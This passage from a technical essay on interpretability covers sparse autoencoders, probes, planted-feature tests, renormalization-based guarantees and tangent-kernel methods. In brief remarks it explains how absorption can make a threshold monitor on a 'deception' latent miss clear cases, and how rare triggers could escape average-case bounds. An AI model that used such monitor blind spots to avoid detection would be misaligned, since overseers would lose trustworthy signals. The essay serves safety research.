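Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that such experiments don't test whether SAEs are complete. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce classifiers that generalise better than ordinary probes. The experiments with a few latents instead test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on few concepts. His objection to those experiments is fair, but it doesn't explain why probes did worse on the full reconstructions.

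Another reply is that probes and SAEs do different jobs. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that SAEs are most useful when nobody knows which concept to look for, such as when researchers want to know what makes people click on a headline. Similarly, SAE latents led Smith and colleagues to the brackets in their prompts. Kantamneni and colleagues also used SAEs to find hidden flaws in data sets, though ordinary probes could find the same flaws.

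An SAE is therefore a reasonable source of candidate features, but it can't show that a feature is missing from the model. A rare concept that nobody has thought of is the most likely to have no latent, and nobody can train a probe for a concept they haven't identified.

### Does changing the feature change the output?

If two inputs differ only in one feature and the model gives different outputs, every layer in between must have carried the difference. This follows from the data processing inequality, provided that we count all token positions together and the model adds no randomness. The test needs no access to the model's activations, and different outputs rule out erasure for those inputs even if a probe or an SAE failed to find the feature.

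Probing alone doesn't show use, so a second version of the test changes the representation:

1. Estimate the feature's direction, for example from the average difference between matched inputs with and without it.
2. Move the representation along that direction by the usual difference between the two groups.
3. Measure how the output changes, and compare this with equally large moves in random directions.

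In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) treat a pattern of activity as representing a feature if one can reliably decode the feature from the pattern and if changing the pattern alters behaviour as expected. If one can decode the feature but changing the pattern doesn't affect the output, the model probably doesn't use the feature, unless the change was made along the wrong direction or the model has a second copy elsewhere.

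A successful edit doesn't prove that an SAE has found the model's own features, as Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) showed in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs while using random values to fix or constrain either the latents' directions or the patterns that activate them. These SAEs scored 0.73 on a test of targeted edits, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones. On a test of how well individual latents matched known concepts, they scored 0.69, compared with 0.72.

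One version of the constrained SAEs was only partly random. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, which left up to 36% of its squared length to be learned from data. The results still show that good scores on these tests are weak evidence for a dictionary.

### Is the tool's error larger for some groups?

An SAE's average reconstruction error can hide failures on rare inputs, so researchers should also compute the error for each group of inputs. If an SAE fails to reconstruct 50% of the squared length of vectors from a dialect that makes up 0.1% of the text, and 20% for all other vectors, the average is only 20.03%.

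Even the group's own error can hide the loss of a faint feature. If the feature makes up 1% of a vector's squared length, losing it completely raises the error by at most one percentage point. A more sensitive measure uses the feature's direction w and compares inputs with and without the feature:

share retained = (difference in average w·x̂) / (difference in average w·x)

Here x is the representation and x̂ is the reconstruction. If the two groups differ by 4 along w in the representation and by 0.5 in the reconstruction, the SAE has retained one eighth of the signal. The sparsity penalty shrinks most signals somewhat, so we need to compare this fraction with the fraction retained for common features of similar strength.

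A large error on one group of texts shows that the tool reconstructs their representations poorly, but it doesn't identify the missing feature, because the texts may be unusual in several ways at once. Comparing texts from that group with and without a suspected feature helps narrow down the cause. None of this shows what the model itself has lost, because the error measures only the difference between the model's representation and the tool's reconstruction of it.

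### How rare a feature can the tool recover?

The most direct way to find a tool's limits is to plant features with known directions and frequencies. A researcher could add a new direction to the real representations of one token in 1,000, train the SAE on the modified data and check whether any latent matches that direction. Repeating this at lower frequencies, such as one in 10,000 and one in 100,000, would show the lowest frequency at which the SAE still finds the feature. Each frequency needs several trials. If the SAE finds the feature in 20 trials out of 20, its true success rate is at least 86%, with 95% confidence.

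Korznikov and colleagues (2026) and *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) used entirely artificial representations, for which the researchers knew every feature.

| | Korznikov and colleagues | Chanin and Garriga-Alonso |
|---|---|---|
| Planted features | 3,200 in 100 dimensions | 16,384 in 768 dimensions |
| Frequency of each feature | 1 in 16 to 1 in 316,000 | 2 in 5 to 1 in 2,000 |
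| Features active at once, on average | 20 | 34 |
| Latents in the SAE | 3,200 | 4,096 |
| Structure | Independent features | Correlated features, some in hierarchies |

Korznikov and colleagues tested four SAE designs. All four explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered only 7–9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. If they were exactly the most common, the rarest feature recovered would appear in about one in 35 samples for the three weaker designs and one in 1,100 for TopK.

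Such different dictionaries can reconstruct equally well because some features are much more common than others. The study's settings imply that the most common 8% of features account for 55% of all activations, and the most common 43% for nearly 99%. The remaining features hardly affect the average error.

Recovery depended on the tool's design as well as on rarity. When every feature was active in 0.6% of samples, TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, but another design, BatchTopK, recovered three out of 3,200. The two differ mainly in whether the limit on active latents applies to each sample or to a whole batch. The test was also unusually crowded, with 20 features active at once in only 100 dimensions.

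Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured how well each latent indicated when its best-matching feature was active. The best SAEs reached an F1 score of about 0.88. Logistic probes trained on the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The representations therefore contained information that the SAEs failed to separate fully. The true gap is probably larger, because the SAE score is an average over latents. With 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, many features have no latent of their own, and their absence doesn't lower the average.

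The SAEs that choose their latents one after another reconstructed best in this study but recovered the true features poorly. As the features overlapped more, these SAEs' reconstructions improved and their recovery got worse. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same artificial data to check whether standard benchmark scores reflect true recovery. It measures separately whether a latent has the right direction and whether it is active at the right times, since a tool can get one right without the other.

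There is also a theoretical frequency limit. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume that representations are sparse sums of fixed directions. They prove that a well-trained dictionary with m latents recovers every feature whose frequency is at least

C · T(m)

T(m) is the combined frequency of all features rarer than the m-th most common one, and C is a constant. If frequency falls with rank i as i^−1.5, the theorem guarantees recovery of only ten times as many features with a thousand times as many latents. In simulations, the dictionaries recovered far more than the theorem guarantees. Nobody knows C or the full list of frequencies for a real model, so the theorem can't replace planting.

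Planted features are an easy case because they have fixed directions, while some real features vary continuously or change with context. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that an SAE that fails on planted features is unlikely to work on a real model, but success doesn't guarantee that it will find real features of the same frequency. Planting features in the representations also tests only the tool. To find how rare a feature can be before the model fails to learn it, researchers would have to plant features in the model's training data.

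### Methods that favour large signals

Many analyses rank signals by size, so they can miss a small signal even when the model depends on it. Principal component analysis, for example, keeps the directions with the most variance. In one of the networks that Lampinen and colleagues trained on an easy and a hard feature, the easy one accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%. In a plot of the top components, the inputs clustered clearly by the easy feature, and the hard one had no visible influence.

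Similarity measures can also miss a feature that the network kept. Representational similarity analysis computes the distances between a network's representations of every pair of inputs, then correlates them with the corresponding distances in another network. Suppose one network represents two independent bits, each +1 or −1, as (3A, B), while a second represents only A and a third only B. Using squared distances, the first network has a correlation of 0.99 with the A-only network and −0.41 with the B-only network, even though anyone can read B perfectly from its second coordinate.

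Likewise, a trained network that had learned both an easy and a hard task looked much like one trained only on the easy task and very different from one trained only on the hard task. In some comparisons, networks trained on the same hard tasks were less similar to each other than to networks trained on easier tasks. Two systems may therefore look highly similar only because they share simple features. They may also compute the same hard feature in different ways, so low similarity doesn't show that one of them lacks a feature.

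Principal components also depend heavily on the data. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg compared dictionaries trained on different collections of text. Between 26% and 59% of SAE directions had a close match in the other dictionary, while the share for principal components was typically about 1% and at most 15%. SAEs are less sensitive to the data by this measure, although they also favour common features.

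Ranking by average effect causes similar problems when researchers prune a circuit, the set of components they consider responsible for a behaviour. A component active on one token in 100,000 that changes the loss there by 5 has an average effect of 0.00005. A component active on one token in ten that changes the loss there by 0.001 has twice the average effect. Pruning by average effect would remove the first component before the second.

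Some selection rules exclude rare features altogether. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, score each latent by the 99th percentile of its estimated effect on the loss, then keep the smallest set that covers 90% of the total score. A latent active on fewer than 1% of tokens has no effect on the rest, so it scores zero however strong its effect is when active. This suits their goal of finding a small core of repeatedly useful latents (they kept 197), but a rare feature's absence from that core is no evidence that the model lacks it.

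Researchers who rank latents by activation strength can miss faint occurrences of a feature. To check for a rare feature, they should measure a component's effect on inputs that contain the feature rather than its average effect over all text.

### What a negative finding should state

"The model does not represent this concept" is a much stronger claim than most searches can support. A useful negative finding gives the frequency, the data and the decoder for which the researchers would have detected the feature. Here is an invented example:

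> We searched the residual stream at layer 20 on 50 million tokens of English web text, which contained 500 examples of the concept in 180 documents. Neither a linear probe nor a two-layer network detected the concept better than it did in a randomly initialised model. With the same data and decoders, we detected a planted feature in 19 of 20 trials. The planted feature occurred once in 100,000 tokens and was a tenth as long as a typical vector. We did not test other layers or languages.

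The statement should include the strength of the planted feature, because the method could have missed a weaker one that occurred just as often. For an SAE, the statement should also give the number of latents, the rule for matching a latent to the concept, and the result of a probe on the original representation. If researchers found no examples of the concept in N tokens, they can say only that it probably occurs less than 3/N of the time in that kind of text. If they did not plant a feature to test their method, they should report only that they did not find the concept, not that the model lost it.

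## Can renormalization give guarantees about what an explanation leaves out?

If a tool can't find every feature, it would help to know how much the missing ones could change the model's behaviour. A guarantee would only have to put an upper limit on that change, without identifying the features. In February 2026 Greenspan and colleagues proposed using the renormalization group (RG) to obtain such limits, in a research programme they call scale-aware interpretability.

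### Two cutoffs that should match

The proposal distinguishes two kinds of coarse-graining. In implicit renormalization, the model drops detail during training or while processing an input. In explicit renormalization, researchers drop detail when they analyse the finished model, for example by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE), clustering neurons or keeping only the largest principal components.

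Each kind has its own cutoff. The model's cutoff is the finest structure in the data that it has learned to represent. The tool's cutoff depends on choices such as the number of latents or the share of variance to keep. Greenspan and colleagues want the two cutoffs to match. If the tool's cutoff is coarser, the explanation omits features that the model has learned. If the tool's cutoff is finer, the explanation may describe noise or break one feature into fragments. They accept a coarser explanation when a researcher wants one, but the omitted features are then real, so someone has to show that those features don't matter for the question being asked.

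Nobody can yet measure a model's cutoff directly, and a model may have several. In a language model, scale could mean how long a property of the text lasts. For example, a topic persists for pages, while a verb's tense persists for a few words. Scale could also mean a mode's eigenvalue, which may not give the same ranking.

### A bound on ignored changes

To state the guarantee, researchers have to choose which features to keep, which quantity to protect and how much error to tolerate. Let h be the model's representation of an input, and let F(h) be the protected quantity, such as the log-odds that the model complies with a harmful request. Let δ be a change to h confined to the directions that the explanation ignores. Separation of scales then means that

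|F(h + δ) − F(h)| ≤ ε

for every input in scope and every δ up to some maximum length r. Without a maximum length, even a very weak influence could break the bound. If F is a weighted sum of the components of h, the largest possible change is r times the length of the weight vector in the ignored directions.

Suppose h has two independent components, h₁ with a standard deviation of 1 and h₂ with a standard deviation of 0.05. The second accounts for only 0.25% of the variance, so an analysis that keeps 99% of the variance would drop it. Let F = h₁ + w·h₂, and allow changes to h₂ of up to 0.1, twice its standard deviation.

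| Output weight w | Share of the output's variance due to h₂ | Largest change in the output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0025% | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.25% | 0.1 |
| 20 | 50% | 2 |
| 100 | 96% | 10 |

With a tolerance of 0.5, the bound holds only if w is at most 5. At w = 100, the direction the analysis discarded controls nearly the whole output. Lampinen and colleagues found a milder case in trained networks, where a feature with little variance was essential for one output.

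In this example, we can calculate ε from the weights alone. In a deep network, the sensitivity varies with the input, so a proof has to cover the most sensitive point that any allowed change can reach.

### Eigenmodes of the tangent kernel

A safer tool would take a direction's effect on the output into account as well as its size. One candidate is the neural tangent kernel:

K(x,x′) = Σᵢ ∂F(x)/∂θᵢ · ∂F(x′)/∂θᵢ

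The sum runs over the network's weights θᵢ. The kernel measures how much a small training step on input x would change the output for input x′. Each of its eigenvectors assigns a number to every input in a data set, so researchers can test whether that number correlates with a known feature.

Jennifer Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, ran this test on trained networks, including a small one that had learned to add two numbers, a and b, modulo 29. Networks of this kind solve the task with sine and cosine waves, so the right features are known. The kernel's eigenvalues fell sharply after the first 56 and again after the next 56. The first 56 eigenvectors almost exactly covered the waves in a and b separately, scoring 27.5 out of a possible 28 for the waves in a. The next 56 covered the waves in a + b, scoring 26.5. Random directions scored about 1.8.

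The second block formed during training, fastest around when the network began to generalize. But the first block existed before training, because it follows from the data and the architecture. So a gap between eigenvalues, which Greenspan and colleagues list as a possible sign of the model's cutoff, is not always a sign of learning.

Lin also tried the method on Gemma-3-270M, a small language model, with 1,024 passages from simple children's stories. Lin searched the top 25 kernel directions in each layer for the one that best detected each of 14 grammatical features of the predicted next word, such as whether it was a noun or in the past tense. The kernel directions detected 13 of the 14 features better than principal components did. On average, they ranked a random example with the feature above one without it 89% of the time, compared with 85% for principal components.

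These were common features, since each had to occur in at least 30 of the 1,024 passages. The results are also correlational, as Lin points out, because nobody changed the model along these directions to see what happened. The experiment also puts no limit on the effect of the directions below the top 25.

Which weights the kernel includes can also reverse the ranking. In the example with w = 100, suppose the kernel includes only the output weights. The derivative of F with respect to those weights is h itself, so the kernel ranks directions by variance, as principal components do, and puts h₂ last. Now suppose h₁ and h₂ are two inputs, each multiplied by an earlier weight equal to 1, and the kernel includes only those earlier weights. The eigenvalues are then in the ratio 1 to 25, so h₂ comes first.

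### Clustering with a random walk

A post on the personal blog Fruit of Preterition, written with Claude, suggests a way to determine the number of groups from the kernel, but reports no experiments. The method defines a random walk that is more likely to step between inputs that the kernel links strongly, so the walk rarely leaves a tightly linked group. The walk's transition matrix has as many eigenvalues at or near 1 as there are such groups. For an eigenvalue λ just below 1, −1/ln λ is roughly the number of steps until the walk's position no longer depends on the group where it started.

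For two equal groups with a 1% chance of switching at each step, the walker stays in a group for 100 steps on average. The second eigenvalue is 0.98, so the influence of the starting group fades over about 50 steps. If all the other eigenvalues are below 0.3, movement within the groups settles in about one step, and the wide gap justifies describing the system as two groups. If the eigenvalues instead fell smoothly from 0.98 to zero, no number of groups would stand out, and the method would show that the scales do not separate.

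Small groups are a problem here too, but the method has a partial remedy. Suppose 5 inputs out of 10,000 form a group, and any two inputs in the same group are 100 times as similar as two in different groups. Because the other 9,995 inputs are so numerous, a walker in the small group stays there only 5% of the time. The standard construction can correct for this crowding by first dividing each similarity by the product of the two inputs' total similarities. The walker then stays 83% of the time, which makes the small group much easier to detect.

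The same method can cluster weights instead of inputs. The post suggests doing this separately for each type of input, because a weight that belongs to both a circuit for the digit 3 and a circuit for the digit 8 would link the two circuits if all inputs were analyzed together. If this is right, the groups of weights should be clearer within each type than across all inputs.

Even a clear gap would show only that the groups are weakly linked in the kernel. Differences within a group could still affect the output, so the gap would not establish a bound on it. The post describes the method as coarse-graining inspired by RG because no one has yet found a counterpart to RG's fixed points.

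### Matryoshka sparse autoencoders

Matryoshka SAEs provide several levels of detail at once. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained one with 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2B. The first 2,048 latents had to reconstruct the representation on their own, then the first 6,144, and so on through five levels. Training minimised the sum of the five reconstruction errors.

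This discourages feature absorption. In the earlier example, the vector for "short" had a component of length 3 for "starts with S" and one of length 4 for the word itself. An ordinary SAE lowers its sparsity penalty by using a single latent for both. In a Matryoshka SAE, the smallest dictionary may have room for the "starts with S" latent but not for one specific to "short". The squared error at that level is then 16 if the "starts with S" latent fires on "short" and 25 if it doesn't, so training favors keeping it active.

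With an average of 40 active latents per token, the results were:

| | Ordinary BatchTopK SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The slightly worse reconstruction and about 50% more training time seem to be modest drawbacks. But the researchers chose the five sizes, so the levels do not necessarily match any scale in the model. Common and strong features also come first, as in an ordinary SAE, so a rare feature may enter late or not at all, even if it is important. Martin-Linares and Ling add that nesting does not ensure that the same useful features reappear in another training run or at another level of sparsity.

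In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (June 2026) compared six SAE designs on three image encoders. For most designs, they built a hierarchy by linking a specific latent to a general one if the general latent usually fired when the specific one did. Nearly all the hierarchies were shallow. Only one design, a Matryoshka SAE that nests the number of active latents instead of the dictionary size, regularly produced more than two levels. It divided birds into kinds and chickens into roosters, hens and eggs, but it also put angels under birds. With CLIP, an encoder trained on captioned images, it grouped swimming pools with billiard tables, presumably because the word "pool" applies to both.

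Grandien and colleagues also found a weaker kind of absorption, in which the general latent still fires, but less strongly when the specific one fires more strongly. Matryoshka training reduced the all-or-nothing kind but not the weaker kind. A monitor that raises an alarm only when a general "deception" latent passes a threshold could miss a clear case because a more specific latent has taken over part of the signal. The design with a built-in hierarchy did no better. Its general and specific latents fired together, but the specific ones were often more abstract than the general ones or had no clear meaning.

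Other work published since February stays closer to physics. *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (October 2026) combines 500 neurons into 250 blocks and tracks how two couplings change near the moment of grokking. *Interpreting FCDNNs via RG on Exponential Family* (2026) analyzes fully connected networks theoretically, under restrictive assumptions about the data and the training method. Tracking couplings could help identify a scale, but it gives no bound on how much the discarded differences between neurons can change the output.

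### What locality provides

In physics, a bound often comes from locality. In the chain of spins described earlier, with a coupling of 1 and no field, each step along the chain multiplies the correlation by tanh 1, or 0.76. If we flip one spin and hold it there, the average value of a spin n places away changes by

2 · 0.76ⁿ

This is 0.13 for a spin 10 places away and about 0.000002 for one 50 places away. Anyone who cares only about the distant spin can ignore the first spin and state exactly how small the error is.

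A single long-range link removes this protection. If we connect the first spin to the one 50 places away with the same coupling of 1, flipping the first changes the other's average by about 1.5. In a transformer, attention can create such links between any two tokens, and which ones it creates depends on the text.

Greenspan and colleagues reply that distance in a network need not mean distance in the text. For instance, two features might count as close if a kernel links them strongly. The two-dimensional Ising model from physics offers some encouragement. It has a second, equivalent description, and a simple smoothing that is local in that description becomes non-local when translated back into spins. A network that looks non-local could likewise have a local description in other variables, but so far nobody has found one for a language model. *Renormalization Redux*, an earlier post by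 members of the group, lists as open questions what counts as local in a network and where the network's natural cutoff lies.

Researchers could also impose locality by deleting long-range interactions from the coarse description, but Greenspan and colleagues point out that this makes the description inexact in the Ising model. Researchers would then need a separate bound on the error from deleting those interactions.

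### Rare inputs with large effects

The proposal's title refers to worst-case guarantees, and its authors want these to cover improbable but catastrophic changes. They also say that researchers can reasonably achieve a probabilistic statement, though a strict bound would be ideal. The difference between the two is large for rare features.

Suppose the ignored part of a representation changes the output by 5 on one input in a million and has no effect otherwise. Its root-mean-square effect is 0.005, which looks negligible.

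A bound on the average effect also limits how often large effects occur. If the root-mean-square effect is at most 0.005, then an effect of 5 or more can occur on at most one input in a million. But a model that handles a billion requests could still produce a thousand such cases. The limit also applies only to inputs drawn from the same distribution, and someone who discovers what triggers a large effect can produce it every time.

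One option is to treat the exceptions separately. A reply in the discussion below *Renormalization Redux* describes how physicists can model the few nearest impurities in a metal one by one and average over those further away. An explanation of a network could similarly describe the few specific circuits active on a given input and treat the rest as statistical background. This would protect rare features, but researchers would still have to find the relevant circuits for each input.

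### Dangerously irrelevant variables

Even in physics, a quantity that shrinks under coarse-graining can still determine the outcome. Michael Fisher introduced the idea of dangerous irrelevant variables in the 1980s to account for such cases.

The standard example is a simple magnet below its critical temperature. Its free energy, which the magnet minimises, depends on the magnetization m:

−a·m² + u·m⁴

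Here a increases as the magnet gets colder, and u is a coupling. The minimum is at m² = a/(2u), where the free energy is −a²/(4u). In more than four dimensions, u is RG-irrelevant. In five dimensions, for example, it halves each time the scale doubles. Setting u to zero would nevertheless make the magnetization grow without limit, because only the u term keeps it finite. As u falls from 1 to 0.01 with a = 1, m² rises from 0.5 to 50. The specific heat is also proportional to 1/u, as *Scaling and Finite-Size Scaling above the Upper Critical Dimension* (2024) explains.

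Temperature plays a similar role at a glass transition, according to *Power laws in physics* (2022). Temperature is irrelevant there in the renormalization-group sense, but the material needs thermal motion to cross energy barriers. As temperature's influence vanishes, the time the material takes to settle grows without limit.

A variable that shrinks at first can also be dangerous, because it may grow later in the flow. *A Scaling Relation for Dangerously Irrelevant Symmetry-Breaking Fields* (2014) studies flows that pass close to one fixed point, where a field shrinks, and then approach another, where it grows. If the field halves in each of ten steps, it falls to about a thousandth of its original strength. If it then doubles in each of the next ten, it returns to its original strength, so dropping it halfway would give the wrong final state.

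*Phase transitions above the upper critical dimension* (2022) quotes the judgement that the phenomenon, "although not common, is not truly exceptional". Nobody knows how common it is in neural networks, but a network can do something similar. In the worked example near the beginning, one layer stored the bit B as a signal of size 0.01, and a later layer could subtract everything else and multiply the remainder by 100. A tool that dropped B at the earlier layer would miss what the later layer depends on. Before ignoring a feature because it shrinks, researchers therefore also have to show that the output does not become more sensitive to it as it gets smaller.

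### A proof or a warning light

Greenspan and colleagues anticipate much of this criticism. They do not claim that networks are renormalizable in the strict sense used in physics, and they list dangerously irrelevant features among the ways their approach could fail. They expect guarantees to appear first in toy models and under restricted conditions, and acknowledge that these may weaken in realistic systems or require too much computation. They plan to start with artificial data that has a known hierarchy, develop a theory of how networks coarse-grain it, and then build a general tool. Their precedent is the path from toy models of superposition to SAEs.

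They also see value in a diagnostic that reports when scales do not separate. Researchers could change a representation along the ignored directions and measure the protected quantity. If that quantity changes by more than the tolerance, the tool may have the wrong notion of scale, the wrong cutoff, or the wrong criterion for ranking features, or one of the ignored features may be dangerously irrelevant.

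Testing an explanation with random changes can greatly underestimate ε. Suppose the explanation ignores 1,000 dimensions and the output is sensitive to only one direction among them. A random change typically has only about 3% (1/√1,000) of the effect of an equally large change along that direction, so random tests could suggest an ε thirty times too small. Using the output's gradient to choose the change solves this for a linear model. In a deep network, a gradient search can miss the worst case, so the largest effect it finds is only a lower limit on ε, and a guarantee needs an upper limit.

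Such a test can be useful even without a proof. A single change that exceeds the tolerance shows that the explanation omits something that matters, and gives researchers a specific input and direction to investigate.
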